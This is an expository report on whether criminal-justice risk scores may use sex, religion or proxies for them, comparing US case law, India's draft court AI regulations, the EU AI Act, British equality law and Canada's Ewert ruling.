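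The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument for two reasons in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). First, it said that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both, and that using sex served accuracy rather than a discriminatory purpose. Second, Loomis had not proved that the sentencing judge relied on his sex rather than the seriousness of the crime and his long record. The judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

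The Wisconsin Supreme Court's reasoning about accuracy has a gap, because it accepted the use of sex as accurate without deciding how COMPAS used it, and nobody in court knew. Loomis believed that being male counted as a risk factor and so raised his score. The state said that men and women answered the same questions and that each person was then compared with a reference group of their own sex. These methods can have opposite effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that a raw total of 20 is higher than the totals of 90% of women but only 70% of men. Under the state's version, a woman with 20 would receive a higher rating than a man with identical answers, so Loomis's sex would have helped him.

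The court also barred judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Reports containing a score must carry written warnings, including one that some studies had raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, but none about sex.

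Although Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren*, the Wisconsin justices noted that he had not brought an equal protection claim, so they did not need to apply intermediate scrutiny to COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. *Loomis* is therefore good authority on due process in Wisconsin, but courts elsewhere can disagree with it. It does not help a developer who wants to score religion, since a federal court would start from *Zant*.

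### Is an accurate group statistic a defence?

The best argument for including sex in a risk score is that a tool that ignores it overstates women's risk. In an invented example, 40% of men and 20% of women with the same record reoffend. A tool trained on equal numbers of each, without data on sex, would give them all a risk of 30%. Some women would then stay in jail because of men's higher risk. For this reason, the legal scholar Melissa Hamilton, whom the Wisconsin justices quoted, considers it unjust to leave sex out of such predictions.

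Starr, whose criticism of demographic scoring the Wisconsin justices also cited, replies that the Supreme Court's sex cases reject this kind of argument even when the averages are true, because the Constitution protects individuals. On this view, a correct average for men does not justify giving a higher score to a man who would not have reoffended. Starr also argues that states should have to show how much accuracy the demographic items add beyond a person's record, and that the more useful question for a judge is how far a given sentence would reduce the risk.

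The example shows why accuracy alone cannot determine whether the law allows an attribute in a risk score. If the example compared two religions instead of men and women, the arithmetic would be the same, but American law would forbid the religion item. A court that accepts sex must therefore explain why sex differs from religion, and the only explanation available under current doctrine is that sex classifications receive intermediate scrutiny.

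Huq (2019) raises a different objection in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, which deals only with race. Huq would judge a tool by its long-term effect on racial inequality and by the net burden it places on a minority. A perfectly accurate tool could fail that test if it sent more Black parents to prison and left their children worse off. The test would count harms that neither *Buck* nor *Loomis* mentions. It would also require far more evidence than the usual validation studies provide, because they don't follow defendants' families for years.

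### What the statutes add

Federal sentencing law may be stricter about sex than the Constitution is. When Congress created the Sentencing Commission in 1984, it required the guidelines to be "entirely neutral" as to offenders' race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status (28 U.S.C. § 994(d)). "Creed" covers religion, but the Commission then added religion by name in a policy statement, section 5H1.10. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2011 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2011) lists the factors, followed by a single sentence: "These factors are not relevant in the determination of a sentence."

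That policy statement belonged to a sentencing step that no longer exists. Judges used to calculate a guideline range, then consider departures from it under policy statements on matters such as personal characteristics, and then weigh the general factors set by Congress (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2025). The National Law Review's *2025 Update to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2025) reports that the middle step was removed on November 1, 2025. Its removal did not lift the bar on religion, because Section 994(d) still binds the Commission and *Zant* rests on the Constitution.

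Neither provision covers everything that happens after sentencing. The First Step Act of 2018 led to the risk tool PATTERN, which scores men and women on separate scales, although sex is not allowed as a factor in the sentencing guidelines. The Act requires an annual check for unwarranted differences in reoffending between people from different demographic groups who received the same risk classification. This is a calibration check, as this report uses the term, and it would not detect unequal false positive rates.

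The Act also allows prisoners to earn credit towards an earlier move out of prison by taking part in a faith-based programme, but it requires the Bureau of Prisons to offer, at every prison, non-religious programmes that also earn credit. This is similar to the distinction in *Kerr v. Farrey*.

State pretrial laws are more specific about race and sex, but the terms that Nguyen and colleagues quote from three of them do not mention religion:

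- **New Jersey:** recommendations for pretrial release must not discriminate by race, ethnicity, gender or socioeconomic status.
- **Illinois:** the statewide tool must not discriminate by race, gender, educational level, socioeconomic status or neighbourhood.
- **California:** authorities must publish risk levels by race or ethnicity, gender and ZIP code, figures on accuracy by race and gender, and any unequal effect by income.

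The omission does not permit scoring religion, because the Constitution applies in all three states. But it means that California's published figures do not have to show how a tool treats religious groups. Illinois is unusual in mentioning neighbourhood, which is a likely proxy.

None of the quoted terms explains what "discriminate" means, and that gap is the main subject of Nguyen and colleagues' study. They searched the legal database Westlaw for constitutional provisions, rulings, statutes and regulations, and looked for three ideas from computer science:

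- **Procedural fairness:** whether a tool may use an attribute as an input at all. Blinding is the usual way to satisfy it.
- **Group fairness:** whether some rate is equal across groups. Demographic parity is one example.
- **Individual fairness:** whether similar people get similar results. Formally, the gap between two people's outcomes must be no larger than the gap between the people themselves, on a chosen measure of difference.

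They found a constitutional basis for all three but saw only the first two in statutes and regulations. For individual fairness, they cite a 1920 Supreme Court ruling that the law should treat people in similar situations alike. They found no legislature that had turned this into a rule for risk tools, perhaps because it would first have to define "similar". Two burglars with the same record are similar in one sense, but people disagree about whether their ages should count. Pennsylvania's regulations list sex and age as risk factors, while those they cite from Illinois and Oregon include neither.

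Nguyen and colleagues cite *Washington v. Davis* (1976) to show that group fairness is relevant, because the Supreme Court said there that a disproportionate effect on one race is "not irrelevant". But the Court ruled in the same case that such an effect alone is not enough to win a constitutional claim, so a county whose tool fails every measure of group fairness may still be acting constitutionally. Nguyen and colleagues also read the Illinois law as a rule about group outcomes, but its ban on discriminating "on the basis of" race could equally be a ban on using race as an input.

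### Proxies and proof of intent

*Washington v. Davis* is the most important case for proxies. Black applicants to the Washington, DC, police failed a written test about four times as often as white applicants, but the Supreme Court upheld the test because nobody had shown a discriminatory purpose. Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*, the Court upheld a hiring preference for military veterans, although over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Massachusetts knew the preference would hurt women, but the Court held that the state had to have acted because of that harm, not merely in spite of it.

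*Beyond Intent*, a student note in the *Harvard Law Review* (2021), finds that a plaintiff can win under these rulings either by proving an intent to harm or by showing that a neutral-looking rule is an "obvious pretext" for a protected attribute. A tool that gave points for any surname on a list of common Muslim surnames would probably count as such a pretext. A tool that gave points for living in a certain district probably would not, even if most residents were Muslim, because its developer could say that the district helps to predict missed court dates.

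Statistics alone rarely prove discriminatory intent. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), lawyers for Warren McCleskey, a Black man on death row in Georgia, presented a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After adjusting for other factors, the study found that people who killed white victims were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as those who killed Black victims. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld McCleskey's sentence, ruling that he would have to prove that Georgia's legislature had enacted or kept the death penalty because it expected a racially discriminatory effect.

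A defendant who challenges a risk tool has the same difficulty proving discriminatory intent. *Beyond More Accurate Algorithms*, a book review in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes two answers that a county can always give. It can say that it bought the tool to reduce racial inequality, so any bad effect arose in spite of its aims. It can also say that the defendant scored high because he has the traits that the tool counts, which is circular but does not mention race. Huq writes that a competent city caught using flawed data would "hardly concede that it was doing so intentionally".

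The student note proposes a way round this, based on jury selection cases. In those cases, courts already infer a discriminatory purpose from a large disparity plus one further fact, such as a selection method that is easy to abuse. The government must then give a neutral reason. Extending this approach to risk tools would make the state explain the score, which it is better placed to do than a defendant in jail. It might not change many results because, as the note acknowledges, prosecutors find it easy to give neutral reasons for removing jurors.

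Defendants can also make some arguments specific to religion. In *Lukumi*, the Supreme Court inferred that ordinances targeted Santería, though they did not name it, because they exempted so many other kinds of animal killing, including kosher slaughter. A risk tool with a similar pattern of exceptions might be unconstitutional for the same reason. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 does not require proof of intent. It subjects even neutral federal rules to strict scrutiny if they substantially burden someone's religious practice. A man who had left his job to study at a seminary could try this argument against the employment item in the federal pretrial tool. But the Act protects practice, so it would do little for someone whose score rose because of a surname, and it has not applied to the states since 1997.

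Civil rights statutes used to offer a way to challenge a risk score because of its discriminatory effects. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including many courts. It has never covered religion or sex, though a Sikh or Jewish defendant can use it against discrimination based on ancestry. Federal agencies interpreted Title VI to cover indirect discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate impact. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals could not sue under Title VI for disparate impact, so enforcement depended on the agencies.

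The agencies have since been told to stop pursuing disparate impact liability. The law firm Pillsbury notes that an executive order of April 2025 turned federal policy against it, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its own Title VI regulations. A separate law on criminal justice grants, the Safe Streets Act of 1968, does cover religion and sex, but a complaint under it would also go to the Justice Department.

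The department still objects to deliberately chosen proxies. Its 2025 guidance for bodies with federal funding, as quoted by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, condemns the intentional use of "ostensibly neutral criteria that function as substitutes for explicit consideration" of a protected attribute. Under this definition, a developer who picks a district because it correlates with religion is at risk, but one whose model selects the same district automatically is not, even though the defendants who live there get the same scores.

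States can make discrimination easier to prove. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020, written in response to *McCleskey*, lets defendants challenge a sentence with statistical evidence and without proving intent. It covers race, ethnicity and national origin, but not religion.

### What the Harvard admissions ruling changes

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court barred Harvard and the University of North Carolina from using race itself as a factor in admissions. It held that the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure. It also held that race may never count against an applicant and that universities may not assume people think alike because they share a race.

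The 2023 ruling on university admissions changes little for an item that adds points for being Black, because such an item would have failed before. But a developer can no longer argue that universities are allowed to treat race as one factor among many. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives. A defendant could likewise tell a judge about discrimination at school or work, which is different from inferring it from a box marked "Black" on a form.

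The ruling matters more for people who want to make tools fairer. If a county found that its tool wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than others, and responded by setting them a higher threshold for "high risk", it would be openly sorting defendants by race. It would have to defend that under strict scrutiny with a measurable goal. Other fixes are easier to defend. The legal scholar Crystal Yang and the economist Will Dobbie argue that a developer may lawfully use race in training if the finished tool does not use it when scoring. The Court in *Harvard* did not rule on that method or address sex.

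The White House memo *Eliminating Funding of Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) treats using race, sex or other protected characteristics to decide who gets jobs, places on programmes or similar benefits as unlawful, except in the rare cases that survive the relevant level of scrutiny. The memo concerns federal funding, not sentencing, but a state that used a sex-based score to choose people for a federally funded rehabilitation programme might have to justify that use under the memo. The federal government uses its own sex-based tool, PATTERN, for a similar purpose.

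## What do India, the European Union, Britain and Canada allow?

India's Supreme Court has proposed the strictest rule of the four, a ban on AI risk scores in every court in the country, whatever factors the scores use. The ban was still a draft in late November 2026. The European Union already bans some crime prediction and will regulate much of the rest as high-risk from December 2027. Britain and Canada have no statute written for risk tools, so general duties on equality, data protection and accuracy apply. Adding a point for a defendant's religion would almost certainly be unlawful in all four. They differ more from US constitutional law in how they treat proxies, because claimants do not always have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

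### Equality under India's Constitution

Article 14 of the Constitution guarantees everyone in India equality before the law and the equal protection of the laws. The state may still treat groups differently if there is a real difference between them that is rationally connected to the rule's purpose. Judges can also strike down a rule as manifestly arbitrary. A score that used age would probably satisfy Article 14, since age has a plausible link to reoffending.

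Article 15(1) forbids the state to discriminate against citizens "on grounds only of religion, race, caste, sex, place of birth", so a foreign defendant would have to rely on Article 14. Because of the word "only", employers and governments could once defend discrimination by arguing that it rested partly on another ground. In *Air India v. Nergesh Meerza* (1981), the Supreme Court accepted some worse conditions for air hostesses than for male cabin crew, partly because it thought the difference rested on more than sex. A developer could try the same argument for a score that counted religion alongside a criminal record, but it would probably fail today. In *Navtej Singh Johar v. Union of India* (2018), the judgment that decriminalised gay sex, Justice D.Y. Chandrachud criticised this reading and wrote that discrimination built on stereotypes about a protected group cannot stand.

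Chandrachud also wrote the leading judgment on indirect discrimination, *Nitisha v. Union of India* (2021). The Indian Army had held middle-aged women officers to a fitness standard that male officers had faced when much younger. The Court found this discriminatory, using a two-step test from Canada. A judge asks whether a rule affects one group disproportionately, and then whether it reinforces or worsens a disadvantage the group already has. Neither step requires proof of intent. Using a defendant's district in a risk tool could be discriminatory under this test if it kept more Muslim defendants in jail, even if the tool's developer had never thought about religion. But *Nitisha* concerned sex and army careers, and no Indian court appears to have applied it to a prediction about a defendant.

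In *Sukanya Shantha v. Union of India* (2024), India's Supreme Court struck down state prison rules that divided work by caste. Some rules named castes, while others gave cleaning jobs to prisoners from communities "accustomed" to such work, wording the Court also treated as caste discrimination. It also ordered prisons to delete the caste column from their registers. This removes a direct input from any future model, but makes it harder to check the model for caste bias.

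### What the Indian draft prohibits

In June 2026 the Supreme Court's AI committee proposed rules that go well beyond equality law. The draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026*, which the Supreme Court of India (2026) released for comment, define "Risk Scoring" as using an AI system to give an individual a number or category that purports to estimate the probability of some future behaviour, specifically including committing an offence, reoffending and failing to appear in court.

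Regulation 20 lists nine prohibited uses. Five of them matter most for bail and sentencing:

- **20(1)(b):** Courts may not reach a judgment, order or finding through an algorithm alone, or solely on the basis of AI-generated material.
- **20(1)(c):** AI may not adjudicate or sentence without mandatory human review, and judges must treat its output on those questions as advisory.
- **20(1)(d):** Courts may not use Risk Scoring "for any purpose", including to assess flight risk, reoffending, bail eligibility or the credibility of parties and witnesses.
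- **20(1)(e):** Courts may not use undisclosed, opaque or unexplainable AI where it may materially affect someone's rights or liberty.
- **20(1)(f):** Courts may not use AI to predict, profile or infer the future conduct of parties, accused persons, witnesses or lawyers.

The remaining four cover training on personal data, surveillance, undisclosed AI evidence and the confidentiality of judges' deliberations. Regulation 56 lets a chief justice relax other parts of the regulations in particular cases, but no authority could relax regulation 20.

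COMPAS would violate items (d) and (f), and probably (e), because its weights are secret. Removing sex from its inputs would not change this, because the ban applies to the score itself.

It is less clear how the regulations apply to judgment prediction. The Indian Bail Prediction System forecasts the judge's ruling, so it does not fit the definition of Risk Scoring, and item (f), which bars AI from predicting certain people's conduct, does not list judges. But item (d) explicitly mentions bail eligibility, and regulation 16 bars courts from deploying AI for "dispute-outcome prediction". Together, these two provisions would almost certainly keep the system out of a bail hearing. They probably would not stop researchers from building such models, or a lawyer from using one privately to advise a client, because the regulations govern court processes.

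The draft also does not settle whether item (c) allows some tools at sentencing. A court could argue that a tool like Malaysia's, which recommends a range based on earlier sentences, only gives advice. An opponent could reply that the range is a forecast of what a typical judge would do, so regulation 16 forbids it.

Regulation 6(2) applies more widely, to translation and legal research tools as well as predictions. It forbids courts from deploying any AI system that "perpetuates, amplifies, or introduces bias" on grounds that include race, religion, caste and sex. Because the rule covers systems that perpetuate bias, a court could not deploy a model that copied a biased pattern from past rulings, even if the model added no bias of its own. Regulation 14(2) also bans systems trained on "demonstrably biased datasets".

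Neither provision defines bias, explains how to measure it or mentions proxies. They are also harder to enforce than regulation 20. Someone harmed by a use that regulation 20 prohibits can apply to the court for an order under regulation 52, but that procedure does not cover bias under regulation 6. The draft requires courts to carry out audits in-house at least once a year, and they could not send the code or data to an auditor outside their premises.

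The regulations also do not cover the police. An officer could still use software to score a suspect, although a court would have to decide whether it could consider the result. In August 2026 an advocate asked the Supreme Court to order binding guidelines on government AI and a public bias audit of tools that included predictive policing. According to The Pioneer's *SC asks authorities to consider suggestions on framing guidelines on AI ethics* (2026), the judges replied, "We are not experts," and left the matter to the authorities.

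### The debate over the draft

The regulations have no fixed start date. The Chief Justice of India would bring them into force for the Supreme Court, and the chief justice of each High Court would do the same for that court and the courts below it. The ban could therefore apply to magistrates in one state years before it applies to those in another. The public had until 15 July 2026 to comment, and the courts do not appear to have adopted the text since. On 24 November, the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still called the rules a draft.

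The Supreme Court's power to impose them is also doubtful. Dave (2026), a Delhi lawyer, points out in *Whether Draft AI Rules Apply To High Courts* that the draft names no source of authority. The Constitution lets the Supreme Court make rules for its own practice and procedure, with the President's approval, but does not put it in administrative charge of the High Courts. Dave also describes a blanket ban on risk scoring as a value judgment for elected lawmakers, citing as precedent a 2002 decision in which seven Supreme Court judges disapproved the Court's own earlier time limits for trials as judicial legislation. The Court could avoid much of this problem by offering the text as a model that each High Court was free to adopt, but the ban on scores would then no longer apply nationwide.

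Lawyers' bodies have mostly objected to other parts of the draft. The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, which represents lawyers entitled to file cases there, wants to remove a duty to disclose AI use in court filings. It argues that lawyers already answer for everything they file, according to Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers*. The association also wants courts to keep AI out of functions that directly affect litigants' rights until safeguards are ready, and to audit the tools they already use. The Bar Council of India likewise holds that only lawyers can be responsible for errors in AI-generated material, according to The Week's *Supreme Court extends consultation on AI rules for courts* (2026).

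Some critics think the draft pushes courts too hard to adopt AI. Regulation 16 creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption and requires courts to record their reasons for refusing a system. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R, in *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations*, argue that this wrongly puts the burden of justification on courts that refuse AI, since nobody has shown that it improves judicial outcomes without weakening constitutional values. They also object that the draft treats explainability as a principle but gives litigants no right to an explanation. *Comments on the draft 'Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence'* (2026), by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, warns that AI could worsen existing inequalities and criticises the draft for not classifying tools by risk.

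Chandrachud, who retired as Chief Justice in 2024, supported the central ban in a speech on 28 November 2026. Jha, in *Bail can't be based on probability scores*, lists the five tests that Chandrachud proposed for any AI tool in a courtroom:

1. Human judges keep control of judicial decisions.
2. Courts do not use AI probability scores in matters of personal liberty.
3. Litigants learn when a court uses AI in their case.
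4. The technology reaches people without digital access.
5. Secure systems and sovereign databases protect sensitive court data.

A tool would have to pass all five. The tests have no legal force, and none directly concerns discrimination. A translation tool that made more mistakes in one religious community's language could pass them all but might break regulation 6(2).

### The European Union's partial ban

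Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned using AI systems to predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example their behaviour or reliability. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of residence, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of personal characteristics. Religion is not listed but would surely count.

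Because of the word "solely", the ban probably does not cover a reoffending score that a probation officer combines with interviews and confirmed convictions. It also exempts systems that help a person assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. It does not cover predictions of missed court dates, at least where missing court is not a crime.

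The EU's AI Act classifies many of the criminal justice tools it does not ban as high-risk. One category covers tools that police, prison or probation authorities use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending, if the assessment does not rest solely on profiling. Another covers tools that help a judge research facts and law or apply the law to a case, which would include a system that recommended a bail ruling. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and must design the system so that a person can oversee it. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use one.

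These duties were to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems. Until then, a court or prison service can use a reoffending tool without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, as long as Article 5 doesn't ban the tool and it complies with other law.

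The most important of those other laws for religion is the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which governs personal data in policing, criminal courts and prisons. Authorities may process data that reveal religious beliefs or racial origin only where strictly necessary, with safeguards and on one of a few legal grounds. Article 11(3) prohibits profiling that "results in discrimination" based on such data. The directive's list of sensitive data includes sexual orientation but not sex, so a challenge to a score that discriminated by sex would have to rely on a different law, such as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

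Article 11(3) refers to results, so a developer could break it unintentionally. It is less clear whether it covers a model that never receives a defendant's religion but penalises living in a district where most residents are Muslim, though two 2022 rulings of the EU's Court of Justice suggest that it might. In one, a Lithuanian case under the general data protection rules, the Court held that publishing the name of an official's partner can amount to processing sensitive data, because the name may reveal the official's sexual orientation. By that logic, a surname is also religious data if a system infers religion from it.

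The other ruling, *Ligue des droits humains*, concerned software that checks airline passengers against criteria for terrorism and serious crime. An EU directive bars criteria based on religion or race. The Court read this ban to cover neutral criteria that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. It also ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria without human review. The directive applies to passenger screening, so the ruling does not bind courts that use a bail tool, but a defendant's lawyer would cite it.

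National rules can be stricter. Since 2019, it has been a crime in France to reuse data on judges' identities to analyse, compare or predict their decisions. A French team could not lawfully have used judges' names for a study like the one of the 21 Texas magistrates. The rule protects judges but does not directly help defendants, and it may even stop researchers from finding evidence that a particular judge treats one religious group more harshly.

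### Britain's equality duties and the row over pre-sentence reports

The Equality Act 2010 bars public bodies in Britain from discriminating by religion or belief, race, sex and several other characteristics. Direct discrimination by religion or sex generally cannot be justified, even by accurate statistics. Indirect discrimination is lawful if the body can show that its rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act exempts judicial functions and anything officials do on a judge's instructions, which may protect a score in a report a judge ordered. The exemption does not obviously protect the ministry that designed the scoring system. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS) counts sex, and there seems to be no reported ruling on how that fits with the ban on direct sex discrimination.

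British claimants can challenge proxies more easily than Americans can. In *Essop v. Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a civil service test that ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, for reasons nobody knew. The Court held that the candidates had to show only that the test put the group and the individual at a disadvantage, not why it did. The facts resemble those of *Washington v. Davis*, where claimants challenging a police exam lost because they had not proved discriminatory intent. A Muslim prisoner who could show that OASys gave Muslims higher risk ratings could use the same approach as in *Essop*, and the government would then have to justify the tool. It could do so by showing that the ratings predicted reoffending well and that no less harmful method would work.

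Section 149 of the Act also requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, even before anyone complains. In the *Bridges* case (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept the training data secret, but the judges said that this did not excuse the police. A probation service that bought a secret risk tool would have the same duty to investigate bias, including bias by religion.

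The Data Protection Act 2018 brought the EU directive's rules on criminal justice data into British law, and they still apply after Brexit, with changes. Authorities that process religious data for law enforcement without a person's consent must show that the processing is strictly necessary and meets a further legal condition. Testing religion as a predictor just to see whether it helps would be hard to justify under that standard.

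A political dispute in 2025 led to a new rule that mentions religion. Judges in England and Wales often order a pre-sentence report, in which a probation officer describes the offender's background and usually includes OASys or OGRS scores. In March 2025 the Sentencing Council, the independent body that writes guidelines for judges, published a list of offenders for whom a report would normally be necessary, including women, young adults, pregnant offenders and people "from an ethnic minority, cultural minority, and/or faith minority community".

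Robert Jenrick, then the opposition's justice spokesman, called this "two-tier" justice biased against white and Christian men. The Labour justice secretary, Shabana Mahmood, also objected, saying that access to a report should not depend on a person's race or faith. The council replied that a report only gives the judge more information, and that statistics showed unexplained differences in sentencing between ethnic groups. It refused to change the list, then suspended the guideline just before it was due to take effect because the government was about to legislate.

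Britain's Parliament passed the Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act in June 2025. Guidelines on pre-sentence reports may no longer include provisions "framed by reference to different personal characteristics of an offender", which the Act says include race, religion or belief, and cultural background. Judges can still order a report for anyone who needs one. The Act restricts only what the Sentencing Council may write about who should receive a report, so a report can still contain a score that uses age and sex.

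The council's supporters argued reasonably that more information could reduce unfair sentences, though a report may also draw the judge's attention to a high risk score. The government's objection was strongest for religion, because the council's case relied mainly on evidence about ethnicity. Ethnicity is a poor guide to how groups within the same Asian category, such as Sikhs and Muslims, are treated.

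### Ewert and the duty to validate a tool in Canada

Canadian judges must consider an offender's Indigenous background at sentencing. Under the Criminal Code, they must consider alternatives to prison for all offenders, "with particular attention to the circumstances of Aboriginal offenders". The Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. Gladue* (1999) that judges must take account of the history that has put so many Indigenous people in prison. This rule uses a protected attribute to widen what the judge considers about a person. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Court addressed the separate question of whether a risk tool works for Indigenous people.

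Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man, was serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The federal prison service had assessed him with five psychological and statistical tools that estimated psychopathy or the risk of violent and sexual reoffending. The results could affect his security level and his chances of parole. Ewert argued that developers had tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people, so nobody knew whether a given score meant the same thing for an Indigenous prisoner (the property this report calls calibration).

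He won under an ordinary prison statute. Section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. The service argued that this duty covered facts such as a prisoner's record, and two dissenting judges agreed that it did not extend to the tools. The majority held that it also covered the scores. The service had known for years of concerns that the tools were culturally biased, but had kept using them without the research needed to settle those concerns. The Court said that if the service wanted to keep using the tools, it must find out whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and change or drop them if necessary.

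Ewert's constitutional claims failed. Section 15 of the Canadian Charter guarantees equality without discrimination based on race, religion, sex and other grounds, and does not require proof of intent. But Ewert had to show that the tools harmed his group, and the Court found no evidence that they overstated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher treatment. His claim under the prison statute succeeded because he had to show only that the service had ignored good reasons to doubt the tools.

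The Supreme Court has since made Charter challenges harder. In *R. v. Sharma* (2022), it ruled five to four against an Indigenous woman who had challenged limits on when sentences can be served at home. The majority said she had not produced enough evidence that the limits themselves increased the imprisonment of Indigenous people compared with others.

*Ewert* could help a religious minority, because section 24(1) covers information about every federal offender. The Court also relied on a statutory principle that prison policies must respect cultural differences, and Parliament added religious differences to that principle in 2019. A Muslim prisoner would still need a solid reason to think that a tool might be inaccurate for Muslims. For example, a tool might lower a prisoner's risk score for having no contact with former friends. If 70% of Muslim prisoners but only 40% of others still saw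 old friends at religious services (invented figures), that item might measure attendance at worship as much as criminal ties, and the prison service would have good reason to investigate it.

Canada has no comprehensive law on AI in criminal justice. The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), published on 22 October, calls for a provincial one. The commission's *Project Overview* sorts its 29 recommendations into six groups, including a provincial statute, rules for AI evidence and better access to justice for people whose cases involve AI. The commission also wants standardised risk assessments of AI systems, a public register of those systems and a dedicated body to supervise them. The overview proposes neither a ban on bail or sentencing scores nor a rule on particular inputs such as religion.

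The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism* (2025) had examined such scores separately. The commission's final report has drawn attention largely for what it means for the police. CBA National's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026) introduces it as a response to facial recognition, AI-assisted police reports and predictive policing. Even if Ontario adopted every recommendation, a provincial law would not govern the prison service that assessed Ewert, because offenders sentenced to two years or more go to federal prisons.

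### Banning the score or restricting its inputs

To see how the rules differ, suppose that software estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending and a judge considers the estimate along with other evidence. One version of the software adds a point if the defendant is Muslim. Another adds a point if the defendant lives in a particular district, where most residents happen to be Muslim.

| Place | Point for being Muslim | Point for the district |
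|---|---|---|
| India, if courts adopt the draft | Banned, like every AI risk score | Banned, like every AI risk score |
| European Union | Almost certainly unlawful | Unlawful if the result is discrimination by religion; proxy cases unsettled |
| Britain | Direct discrimination, unless the judicial exemption applies | Needs justification if it disadvantages Muslims, unless the exemption applies |
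| Canada | Almost certainly breaches the Charter | Depends on evidence of harm, or of good reasons to doubt the tool |

India's approach has a clear advantage in the last column because nobody has to show that the district is a proxy for religion, collect data on defendants' faith or decide how much inequality is acceptable. The Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* says that the draft avoids the American debate over COMPAS by excluding comparable tools, whereas the EU regulates many judicial uses of AI without prohibiting them.

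Even if scores were banned, Indian judges would still have to predict whether an applicant for bail might flee or interfere with witnesses, using a file that contains the same name and address. They may well do this worse than a model. In the New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues, judges released almost half of the defendants whom the model rated as the riskiest 1%. Auditors can also rerun a model with a different name or calculate its false positive rate for each group, which they cannot do with a judge's hunch.

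Restricting inputs still allows those checks and keeps any accuracy the tool adds. But a list of forbidden inputs is never complete. A developer can remove religion and district and still have surname, school and place of arrest. The British and Canadian rules on effects handle this problem better, but they work only if someone can measure the effects. For religion, that is often impossible without special permission to collect sensitive data. The EU allows such collection for bias testing under strict conditions.

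The Indian draft and the EU Act cover only what they define as AI systems. If a clerk in Delhi added up nine factors on a paper form, as an American court can with the PSA, the draft's ban on Risk Scoring would probably not apply, even if the points came from the same kind of statistical analysis. Article 15 of the Constitution would then be the main protection against including religion on the form.

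Even a complete ban on scores would leave some AI in the bail process, because the Indian draft lets courts use it to summarise documents, subject to approval and human checking. A summary that mentioned an applicant's mosque and left out his steady job could influence the judge without any score. The draft's main safeguard against this is regulation 6(2), but someone would first have to notice that the summaries treated Muslim applicants differently.

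## How can religion be inferred from a case file that does not state it?

A case file can reveal a defendant's religion through names, addresses, customs and the charge. In South Asia, a computer can tell most Muslims from most Hindus by name alone. Deleting the names helps, but several clues that are weak individually can strongly indicate religion when combined. The fullest attempt to measure what can still be inferred after such deletions concerns race. It comes from California, where prosecutors must make a first decision on many cases from a police report without names or racial descriptions.

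### Names, places and charges as clues

The table lists clues that a bail application or judgment might contain. The examples are invented.

| Clue | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the accused | Abdul, Kuldeep | Hindus and Sikhs share names such as Kuldeep, and converts may keep an old name |
| Names of relatives | "Son of Salim" | Some families include more than one religion |
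| District | An address in a mostly Muslim area | People of other faiths live there too |
| Place of worship | An arrest outside a Sikh temple | The accused may only have been passing |
| Festival | A fight during Eid | The victim may have been the one celebrating |
| Food | A meal of beef | Christians and some Hindus eat it |
| Occupation | A butcher | Who does which job varies from place to place |
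| Language | A statement in Urdu | Some Hindus speak Urdu, and a clerk may have chosen the words |
| Charge | Slaughtering a cow | Police can charge people of any faith |

A name and a charge can point the same way. Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, took 10,000 Hindi case documents from Uttar Pradesh and reduced each one to a few words. They then trained a model to predict bail from those words, and its predictions sometimes changed when they swapped Hindu and Muslim names. One case became this row:

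| Part of the row | Content |
|---|---|
| Keywords | "Mohammad", "cow slaughter", "animals", "recovered", "bore" |
| Crime themes | Murder, riot |
| Outcome | Bail denied |

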